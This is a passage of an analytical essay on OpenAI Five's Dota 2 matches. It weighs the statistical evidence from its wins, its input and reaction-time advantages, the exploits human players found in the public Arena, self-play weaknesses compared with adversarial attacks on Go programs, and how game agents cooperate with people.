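| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins | Two drafts, one "reverse" draft |
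| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 wins | Drafts |

The Benchmark opponents were very good players but not a professional team. OpenAI placed them in the 99.95th percentile, and four of the five had played professionally.

Four days later, the August version of OpenAI Five lost two of its three private games against Team Secret, a strong team, even though it drafted its own heroes and still had the extra couriers. OpenAI removed those couriers before The International, and these earlier losses support its view that removing them did not cause the defeats in Vancouver.

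Its opponents there were not the best in the world either. paiN was one of the top 18 teams, but it had already been knocked out of the tournament. The Chinese players had won an average of about a million dollars each in their careers, but only three of them had ever played together on a competitive team. OpenAI wrote that a third party provided the hero line-ups, while The Register (2018) reported that OpenAI's engineers and the human team agreed on them to keep the game balanced.

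From October on, OpenAI Five won all twelve games. Some wins were one-sided, such as the four against SG Esports, which surrendered each game within 28 minutes. The first two games against Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes each, so they were probably closer.

Only six of the twelve wins followed an ordinary draft, in which OpenAI's search program picked the heroes. In the other six, the line-ups were fixed, identical or reversed. Berner and colleagues don't explain the reverse draft, but presumably each team played the heroes the other had picked. These six wins matter because the draft program can't account for them.

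### How much a few wins can show

Suppose OpenAI Five had the same chance $p$ of winning each game, and that the games were independent. Its chance of winning all of $n$ games would be $p^n$. The lowest win rate at which a clean sweep still has a 5% chance is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Two wins in two games against OG give a one-sided 95% lower bound of $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ on the system's chance of winning a game. A system that lost almost four out of five games to OG would still win 2–0 in one match out of twenty, and a system exactly as good as OG would do so in one match out of four.

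Twelve straight wins are much stronger evidence, because a system no better than its opponents would achieve them only once in 4,096 attempts. The table shows how the bound depends on which games one counts.

| Evidence | Record | Lower bound on the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games against OG | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| Matches since October 2018, each counted once | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Games since October 2018 without an ordinary draft | 6 of 6 | 61% |
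| All games since The International began | 12 of 14 | 61% |
| All games since October 2018 | 12 of 12 | 78% |

The 78% figure depends on pooling games against four opponents, played by several versions of the system, as if they were all repetitions of the same experiment. Games within a match are not fully independent either, since a bad day for SG Esports would have affected all four of its games. Counting each match only once avoids this problem but is too strict, because winning four games in a row is better evidence than winning one.

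Starting the count in October, right after the last defeat, also involves some hindsight. Including the two games at The International lowers the bound to 61%. The later start is still defensible, because OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory three days after the second defeat, and the system kept improving. But for the same reason, the games against Lithium are weak evidence about the version that played OG, which was probably stronger.

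These results make it very likely that OpenAI Five was better than the professional teams it played from October 2018 onward, under the rules used in those matches. Twelve games are too few to tell whether it would have beaten such teams four times out of five or nearly always.

Other game programs had longer tests. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes the record of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by self-play in the early 1990s. It played over a hundred games against some of the world's best players, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by one point. A long series also gives people time to learn how the program plays, but none of the professional teams in the table played OpenAI Five more than four times.

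According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with a line-up meant to exploit two suspected weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its handling of early ambushes and of random events. This makes the match a better test of how the system handled surprises, but a worse measure of how it would have done against OG's usual game.

### The game with the audience's heroes

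In the third game of the Benchmark match, the audience chose such bad heroes for OpenAI Five that its estimated chance of winning was 2.9% at the start. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the system lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

The same estimates put the two earlier wins in a different light. OpenAI Five had given itself a 95% chance after the first draft and 76.2% after the second. These figures assume two equally skilled sides. The rule that 8.3 TrueSkill points correspond to an 80% win rate converts them roughly into rating points:

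$$\Delta = 8.3 \times \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.8)}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. By this measure, the first draft gave OpenAI Five an advantage of about 16 points and the second about 7, while the audience's heroes put it at a disadvantage of about 19. The side with the better line-up won all three games. If the estimates are roughly right for human opponents, the three results say more about the heroes than about who played better.

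So the third game does not show that unfamiliar conditions made the system play badly. Training used random line-ups, so the network must have practised with many bad ones. To win from a 19-point disadvantage, it would have had to be far better than its opponents, and in August 2018 it evidently was not.

A fairer test would have been to give the human team the heroes the audience picked in a fourth game and see whether OpenAI Five beat them as easily. OpenAI later ran similar tests in two mirror matches against SG Esports. Neither side could have better heroes, and OpenAI Five won both.

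### Seventeen heroes out of 117

By April 2019, OpenAI had lifted most of the previous summer's restrictions. Its July 2018 rules still barred several ordinary items and a map-scanning ability called Scan, and did not let heroes summon creatures or copy themselves. Two limits remained in the final version. The system supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and neither side could use the Illusion Rune or three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon), all of which let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues excluded these to avoid the technical complexity of having the agent control more than one unit.

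The hero limit removes most of what professionals prepare for. There are

$$\binom{117}{5} = 167{,}549{,}733$$

possible teams of five from the full pool, but only 6,188 from the 17, or about one in 27,000. In June 2018, when both sides still had to play the same five heroes, OpenAI acknowledged that the limit made the game "very different" from Dota at the highest level. It thought the difference from ordinary public games was smaller. The later pool of 17 brought back a real draft, but professionals still could not use most of the heroes they knew.

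The limit also concentrated the system's practice. Each training game has ten heroes, so with a pool of 17, each hero appears 0.59 times per game on average, compared with 0.085 times with a pool of 117. OpenAI Five therefore had about seven times as much experience with each hero as the same number of games with the full pool would have given it. The professionals had divided their practice among many more heroes.

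Berner and colleagues argue that the limit was not fundamental. In their small experiment, an agent training with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than one with 17. They hypothesize that an agent with Rerun's full resources would reach a similar level with about 20% more training time. (By their own definition of speedup, a factor of 0.8 means 25% more.)

OpenAI tried training the system with up to 25 heroes, but it did not reach professional level with them in time for the match against OG.

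The two results are compatible because they measured different things. The experiment covered only early training, and its test games used only five heroes, which every agent in the comparison had trained with. Adding 75 heroes to the training hardly slowed down learning to play those five, but the experiment did not measure how well the agent played the other 75. The attempt with 25 heroes depended on how well the system played the added heroes. It had to become as good with them as with the heroes it had practised for months, and at a much higher level of skill than in the experiment.

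The experiment therefore only weakly supports the claim that OpenAI Five could have mastered the full game with modest extra effort, and the win over OG is evidence only about Dota 2 with 17 heroes. Tencent's later system with 40 heroes makes it more plausible that the problem was solvable, but it played a different game and needed a different training method.

### What each side could see

A human player sees only part of the map on screen, and has to click on an enemy to check its items or move the view to see a fight in another lane. OpenAI Five received the position, health and items of every visible unit at once, as exact numbers, 7.5 times a second.

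Canaan and colleagues describe this as a major point of debate. They cite an article in the magazine Motherboard that called the system's advantages "basically cheating" and described OpenAI Five as playing "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". The article pointed out that tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

OpenAI's defence was that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that the network received only information available to human players. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to make an effort to gather this information while the network receives it automatically, but they do not believe the difference introduces a significant bias.

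The claim about equal information needs a qualification. According to its log, OpenAI removed "cheating" observations only on 18 August 2018. OpenAI did not specify what these were, but the system must have had them in the Benchmark match and against Team Secret. It no longer had them in its twelve later wins.

OpenAI Five also lacked some information that human players had. Until June 2018, for example, its observations did not include the areas where Sniper's Shrapnel was falling, which human players see on the screen. The system learned to walk out of these areas when its heroes' health began to drop, but not to avoid walking into them.

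Even so, the overall advantage was probably large, because human players have no time to click on ten heroes during a team fight. They have to remember or guess whether an enemy has enough mana for another spell, while OpenAI Five received the exact amount. Berner and colleagues believe such differences matter little, but they give no measurement to support this. They could have tested it by hiding each unit's details from the network until it used an action to inspect that unit, then comparing win rates.

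DeepMind made a change of this kind to AlphaStar. The first version, which beat two professional StarCraft II players in private, could observe the whole visible map at once. For a live match, DeepMind used a version that had to move its camera around the map, and it lost to one of the same players. The loss may not be due to the camera, since it was a single game and the agents differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that such advantages are harmless.

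### Reaction time

In June 2018, OpenAI gave the system's average reaction time as 80 milliseconds. The Register quotes the calculation by Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The system looked at every fourth frame, so by the time it saw an event, 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames had passed, or 1.5 on average. It could respond on the next frame, which makes 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each:

$$(1.5 + 1) \times 33 = 82.5 \text{ ms}$$

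No person reacts this fast. Berner and colleagues cite a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments.

In July, OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. The final system acted one observation late, so it responded 5 to 8 frames (167 to 267 milliseconds) after an event, with an average of 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds). Berner and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to using their machines efficiently, so the slower reactions were not purely a concession to human opponents.

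OpenAI wrote in July that it had seen no evidence of changes in how the system played, and that the system's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. OpenAI published no win rates for the two settings, so it is hard to judge how carefully it checked.

OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds still isn't equivalent to human speed in a match. In a laboratory test, people wait for one signal and press one button, but players in a match have to notice the event first, perhaps while looking at another part of the map, then decide what to do and aim. Berner and colleagues agree that 250 milliseconds is probably too low for a person playing Dota 2. OpenAI Five's reaction time also didn't change with the situation, however many things were happening at once.

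This may explain what Mike Cook saw in August 2018. Canaan and colleagues report that he accepted that 200 milliseconds is in theory comparable to human reaction time, but pointed to moments when the bots interrupted a spell or combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

A related advantage is precision: OpenAI Five's clicks never missed, which no human player can match over a whole game. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) argues that actions per minute matter less in Dota than in StarCraft, but that the system could aim with arbitrary precision and time its actions to the exact frame. The final version was less precise than that. It could place many spells only on a grid of 9 by 9 positions around a target, and it never learned to choose a frame within each group of four.

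### Whether a fair comparison is possible

Canaan and colleagues divide fairness between people and programs into seven dimensions. The table applies them to OpenAI Five.

| Dimension | OpenAI Five | Human team | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Exact data on all visible units at once | A screen, with clicks for details | OpenAI Five |
| Output | Direct commands, constant reaction time | Mouse and keyboard | OpenAI Five |
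| Experience | 45,000 years of play | Years of practice | OpenAI Five |
| Knowledge | Scripted purchases, precomputed values for every draft | Guides, coaches and recorded matches | Unclear |
| Computation | Thousands of processors in training | Five brains | No agreed measure |
| Psychology | No nerves or fatigue | Pressure on stage | OpenAI Five |
| Common sense | None from outside the game | A lifetime of it | Human team |

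In contests between people, organisers usually regulate only the first two. More experience or steadier nerves simply make a person a better player, but people may consider the same advantages unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human, with a human body and history. Success in a single game therefore can't establish human-level intelligence.

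Their argument is a convincing objection to claims about intelligence in general, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that OpenAI Five played Dota 2 better than people. For that claim, 45,000 years of practice is no more unfair than a professional's early start. The system's advantages in input and output are a stronger objection, because a win that depends on perfect clicks and instant information doesn't come from better strategy, which is what OpenAI wanted to study.

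Canaan and colleagues don't demand that programs play with a camera and a robot arm either. This would delay research on strategy until others had solved vision and robotics, and programs would still have some advantage. Even a program that sees only pixels can judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell. They think results with convenient inputs are worth having, and expect later work to remove the advantages step by step. Cook went further, proposing to rethink "the entire idea of humans playing against computers", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts*.

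In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best human team in League of Legends, another MOBA, to play in 2026 against Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI. His post, reproduced in *TLoL* (2025), proposed limits on both input and output. Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a human. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, he also wrote that Grok 5 should be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If it can, it would need far less practice than OpenAI Five did.

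Sheep Esports found that most commentators considered the team T1 the heavy favourite under these limits. The match had no confirmed date in April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克放话* (2026) that Musk was still talking about Grok 5 as a future model in mid-September, so the match cannot have taken place by then.

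Musk's limits would address most of the complaints about OpenAI Five's interface. No match was played under those limits, so nobody knows how much of its advantage over professionals would have remained.

### Why the internal rating can't fill the gap

OpenAI based its TrueSkill ratings on far more games than OpenAI Five played against people. The reference agents got their ratings by playing many games against each other. A new version of OpenAI Five started with its predecessor's rating and played mostly against reference agents rated within 10 points of it, because a game between very unequal agents provides little information. Each game changed only the new version's rating.

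Whenever OpenAI Five became too strong for the agents in the pool, the team added stronger ones. For the published results, the team used a single pool and had every agent play in the final environment.

That last choice favours newer versions, because an agent from August 2018 had never practised on the April 2019 map or with the new items and actions. If an old and a new version are equally skilled, each under the rules it trained with, but the old one wins only 20% of their games under the new rules, the scale would show a gain of 8.3 points despite no gain in skill.

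The published rating curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days of training, about when OpenAI let the network control buyback and moved to a major new version of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues believe that the bias contributed to this bend. Briefly retraining the old agents under the new rules before rating them would have reduced the bias, but it would also have changed the agents being rated.

The ratings can also miss weaknesses that all versions share. If no version learned to handle a certain human tactic, none would use it against the others, so the weakness would not lower any version's rating.

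Berner and colleagues mark on their curve where OpenAI Five began to beat amateurs, professionals and the world champions, but only as informal context. The marks come from the matches against people, so the curve adds no independent evidence about how the system compares with human players. A version that scored 20 points higher than the one that beat OG would beat that version in nearly every game, but it might still lose to a human team using a tactic that neither had faced.

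## Public play: weaknesses and human teammates

After the win over OG, OpenAI ran one more test to find out how exploitable the system was. From the evening of 18 April 2019 until the end of 21 April, anyone who registered for OpenAI Five Arena could play against the bots or alongside them. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot.

### Average strength and exploitability

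An agent's average strength depends on whom it plays. If $w(\pi, \sigma)$ is the probability that agent $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$, and $D$ is some group of opponents, then

$$\text{strength}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\,[\,w(\pi, \sigma)\,]$$

Exploitability depends only on the worst opponent. In a game with two equal sides, perfect play guarantees at least an even chance, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

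This is 0 if nobody can do better than break even against the agent, and 0.5 if some opponent always beats it.

No one can compute the minimum for a game as large as Dota 2. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) propose estimating it by freezing the agent, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and training a second agent to beat it. In a small version of poker, their test agent lost 0.72 per game to a strong general program. An opponent trained specifically against it won about three times as much. This method gives a minimum estimate of how much an agent can lose, because a better opponent may exist.

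Rerun later beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games, which makes OpenAI Five almost maximally exploitable by the formal definition, though Rerun was probably just the better player. Timbers and colleagues similarly note that a chess player who always resigns and a strong one who loses to a single clever line of play both have the maximum exploitability, even though the second is better. They therefore also consider how hard it is to learn to beat an agent. For the Arena, the interesting question was whether people who were weaker than OpenAI Five in an ordinary game could still find a way to win.

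### What the 99.4% measures

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

Many of the wins were games that people abandoned. Players often left when they were losing, and some left after a bad draft, before the match began. OpenAI counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins because its system never abandoned a game. The table shows the result with and without them, along with two other ways of counting.

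| What is counted | OpenAI Five's record | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All games that started | 7,215 wins in 7,257 | 99.4% |
| Games that nobody abandoned | 4,075 wins in 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams that never beat it | 3,164 of 3,193 | 99.1% |
| Games against teams that beat it at least once | About 133 wins in 175 | 76% |

The 99.4% figure is the share of all started games that the human team failed to win. The 99.0% figure covers only games that people played to the end. It probably understates OpenAI Five's strength slightly, because losing teams could remove their game from the count by leaving, while winning teams had every reason to stay. Excluding abandoned games nearly doubles the loss rate, from one game in 173 to one in 98. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes up the two measures by pairing 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate.

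The last row comes from GamesBeat's report that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games. Because this group includes only teams that had won, OpenAI Five's 76% win rate against them underestimates how it would do against other teams of the same skill. The 29 teams played about six games each, compared with an average of just over two for all teams, so persistence may have helped them.

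The number of teams that beat OpenAI Five is less certain than the number of games it lost. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row. If 29 teams shared the 42 wins, the remaining 25 teams would have only 23 wins between them, too few for each to have won once. Player.One, a gaming news site, counts 22 winning teams.

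The likely explanation is that people changed line-ups between games. GamesBeat reports that 115 different players beat the bots, but 29 teams of five have 145 places, so some people must have won in more than one line-up. If Berner and colleagues counted each new line-up as a separate team, a group that replaced one member would appear twice. The ten wins in a row are better attested, since Engadget, GamesBeat and Player.One all report them. Player.One says a player called "ainodehna" led the team.

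### How people won

Humans first won in the 459th game, a little over six hours after the Arena opened. Sputnik International's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in about 45 minutes and led 34 to 24 in kills.

Most of the other winners were also very good. The 115 players had an average solo rating of 6,500, and 63% of them held the game's highest rank, Immortal. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile.

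ONE Esports, an esports news site, describes how the team with ten straight wins played. It relied on split-pushing, in which heroes attack buildings in a lane away from the main enemy group and avoid large fights. The strategy had several parts:

- Heroes killed the bots' creeps before they could reach the human team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots' attacks achieved little.
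- Heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes, attack buildings and get away again.
- The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the bots' ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, and the bots did not return in time to defend it.

This victory came from macro strategy. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large team fights, and the human players made those fights matter less. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described human wins in general in much the same way, saying that people exploited every weakness, slowly built up resources and, most importantly, "never engage Five in a fair fight".

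PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about the Benchmark match in August 2018, had already quoted the view that nobody could beat the bots mechanically, and that a team would have to use fog, items and skills in unexpected ways.

Some of the weaknesses were in the hand-written scripts, which Brockman called "a clear weakness that won't change with training". He thought the network could still learn to deal with invisibility, but the two problems are hard to separate, because players need particular items to reveal invisible heroes and a script bought the bots' items. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 42 losses depended on the scripts.

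Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots have. The winners' ratings support him, since a simple trick would have let many average teams win too. He said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". Four days of public play are weak evidence for that. At 45 minutes a game, all the competitive games add up to less than eight months of play, an amount OpenAI Five's training produced in under four minutes.

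### A frozen agent and opponents who share discoveries

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI turned learning off for the event, so everyone faced the same version. Teams could therefore repeat whatever had worked. Players also shared their observations on Reddit and Discord.

OG had to guess at the system's weaknesses before their match and had only two games to test those guesses, so the match doesn't show whether a team could learn to exploit them. OG's N0tail said afterwards, in an interview that Irpan quotes, that OG would win at least one of five further games and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision. OG never played those games, but one team's ten straight wins in public play suggest that his prediction was reasonable.

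A few teams worked out how to beat OpenAI Five, but the overall human win rate barely changed because new teams kept arriving and losing. People won nine of the first 1,932 games (0.5%) and 33 of the remaining 5,325 (0.6%), a difference small enough to be chance. Brockman said that after the first 1,932 games nobody had yet beaten the system twice in a row, and all the winning streaks came in the later games.

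If humans had had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game, the odds of them winning any given ten games in a row would have been about 1 in $10^{22}$. The system's win rate must therefore have varied widely between opponents. By the same calculation as for the professional matches, ten wins in ten games give a lower bound of 74% on that team's chance of winning each game. The true bound is somewhat lower, because the streak was singled out as the best among thousands of teams.

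The pooled win rate also depends on how often each team chose to play. If the Arena had stayed open until 300 teams had copied the strategy and won ten games each, the 3,000 extra losses would have lowered the win rate from 99.4% to 70% without any change in the agent.

### Why self-play can leave such gaps

A single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game with this property transitive. They prove that any two-sided game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

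$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v, w)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the advantage of agent $v$ over agent $w$, $f$ is each agent's rating, and $c$ is an extra effect of how their styles match up. For every agent, $c$ averages to zero over all possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are all equal and only $c$ matters.

Dota 2 could have a similar circle. Say that a team that stays together beats a team that sends out small hunting parties, because it outnumbers them. Hunting parties beat split-pushers by catching lone heroes, and split-pushers beat the team that stays together, because they take buildings while it looks for a fight. Now suppose that OpenAI Five stays together and has a rating 20 TrueSkill points above a human team. If the human team plays in the same style, OpenAI Five wins about 98% of the time. If the humans split-push, and the match-up is worth 25 points to them,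 OpenAI Five wins only about 31%. (These numbers are invented, but the conversion to win rates is the one OpenAI's ratings imply.)

Self-play searches for a policy that beats the current one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this guarantees overall progress only if the game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The agent also sees only the strategies its opponents play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the best choice. Similarly, if OpenAI Five's copies always preferred team fights, it would have had little practice against a team that refused them. Playing a fifth of its games against past versions couldn't fix this unless one of those versions had split-pushed well. Randomizing the heroes and starting conditions varied the situations it faced, but its opponents were still copies of itself.

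This explanation fits the Arena losses, but OpenAI did not test it. An obvious test would be to train OpenAI Five against a split-pushing opponent and see whether it learns to defend. If it did, the problem was that it had not faced such an opponent in training; otherwise, the cause might be the scripts or the network.

### The comparison with Go

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that self-play provably converges to optimal strategies in two-sided games where nothing is hidden, but can cycle between strategies when information is hidden, as in poker. The proof doesn't apply to Dota 2, because fog of war hides parts of the map. But even in Go, where both players see the whole board, programs trained by self-play have had serious weaknesses.

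*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The best of them won more than 97% of its games, although it was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could easily beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do the same without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. (Researchers call this a "cyclic attack" after the shape of the stones, not after cycles of strategies.)

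Later attempts to fix the weakness only partly worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Each defence helped against known attacks, but newly trained opponents still won. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of its games against a superhuman version of the program, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Letting the program search more moves ahead made attacks harder but did not stop them. Since changing the network hadn't removed the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause.

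The Go results don't prove that OpenAI Five had a similar weakness. The people who beat it were excellent Dota players, whereas the programs that beat KataGo could hardly play Go. But the Go researchers searched far more thoroughly, training opponents that had unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo's network. OpenAI Five could therefore have had a simple weakness that nobody found in the Arena's four days. OpenAI could have looked for one by training an opponent against a frozen copy of OpenAI Five, using 5% of OpenAI Five's training computation, or about a quarter of what Rerun used.

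### Playing alongside people

The Arena's cooperative mode was much more popular than its competitive one, with 35,466 games. (ONE Esports gives 34,466, probably a typo, since OpenAI's announcement has the higher number.) OpenAI had first shown the cooperative mode at the match against OG, where the Dota commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with three bots on each team.

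OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, so OpenAI was surprised by how well it played with human teammates. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match for The International in 2018 but assumed the system would need special training. Testers said they felt supported, learned from the bots and had fun. Sheever described a bot that gave its life for her, adding, "I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates."

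One would expect sacrifices like this with a team spirit of 1, even if the policy did not recognize the teammate as a person.

Testers' impressions are weak evidence of how well the bots cooperated, because bots with such good control of their heroes would be pleasant teammates even if they ignored the humans completely. The commentators' match doesn't show how well they cooperated either, because both teams had three bots and one side had to win. A better test would compare teams of three bots and two people with teams of five people of the same rating, against the same opponents. OpenAI published no results of this kind and didn't report win rates for the cooperative games.

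Carroll and colleagues ran a more careful test the same year in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded human games, did better with real people.

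Their explanation is that mistakes have different effects in competition and cooperation. An agent that learns to beat a very good opponent will usually beat one who makes mistakes, but an agent that learns to rely on a very good partner may do badly when the partner does something else. For instance, two copies of an agent might learn that one always waits at the stove while the other fetches onions. If a person replaces the copy that fetches onions and also waits at the stove, no soup gets made.

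OpenAI's experience doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Cooks in a small kitchen get in each other's way and depend on each other at almost every step, while a Dota hero can collect gold or defend a tower alone for minutes at a time. The three bots on each team could still coordinate with one another. And Carroll and colleagues measured scores, whereas OpenAI mainly reported how people felt.

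Tencent's researchers later studied cooperation with people in Honor of Kings, a game much closer to Dota 2. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023), Gao and colleagues let people and agents send each other short strategic commands about where to go and what to do. Each agent estimated the value of the available commands and followed the one it rated highest. The agents worked reasonably well with different numbers of human teammates and with teammates of different skill levels. The commands are explicit macro decisions, much like the output of a strategy layer, so agents and people can communicate them to each other.

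A year later, the same group studied people's experience of the game in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They had noticed that a strong agent may dominate the match and leave its human partners with little to do. Their method first estimates how well people would achieve their own goals with ordinary agents, then rewards the new agent for helping them do better. Participants preferred playing with these agents, which suggests that winning more games doesn't by itself make an agent a better teammate.

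### How researchers test team agents now

Game companies have a practical reason to care about how bots play with unfamiliar teammates. Li and colleagues point out that bots often fill in when a human player drops out of a match or when the game can't find enough people. Such a bot meets its teammates for the first time and has to adapt to how they play.

The usual test pairs an agent with partners it never trained with, either people or agents from other training runs, and compares the score with what the agent achieves alongside copies of itself. OpenAI could have run this test without human players by putting three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five on a team with two controlled by Rerun.

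Agents trained by self-play can do well on such tests if their training is varied enough. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner but on a huge number of automatically generated tasks, including many different Overcooked kitchens. Though trained without human data, these agents cooperated better with real people than agents from competing methods. An agent that meets a new kitchen every time can't rely on a fixed routine and has to learn general habits, such as staying out of its partner's way. OpenAI Five's random line-ups and starting conditions may have helped it in the same way.

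Tests against people have also become longer. For example, Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent played 306 games against its two human opponents. Each player had far more time to find a weakness than OG did, so a repeatable exploit is much less likely. Such tests would be more informative if researchers routinely reported whether the human's results improved during the series.

Researchers can also search for an agent's weaknesses automatically. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a team of agents plays badly. It is much faster than the attacks on KataGo because it does not train a new opponent. MADRID repeatedly changes the starting situation and keeps the worst cases of many different types, which produces a map of weaknesses rather than a single average or worst case. It found tactical mistakes in TiZero, a program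 that had seemed to master simulated eleven-a-side football. A similar search in Dota 2 could start games with the bots' ancient exposed and an invisible enemy hero nearby, then measure how often the bots return to defend it.
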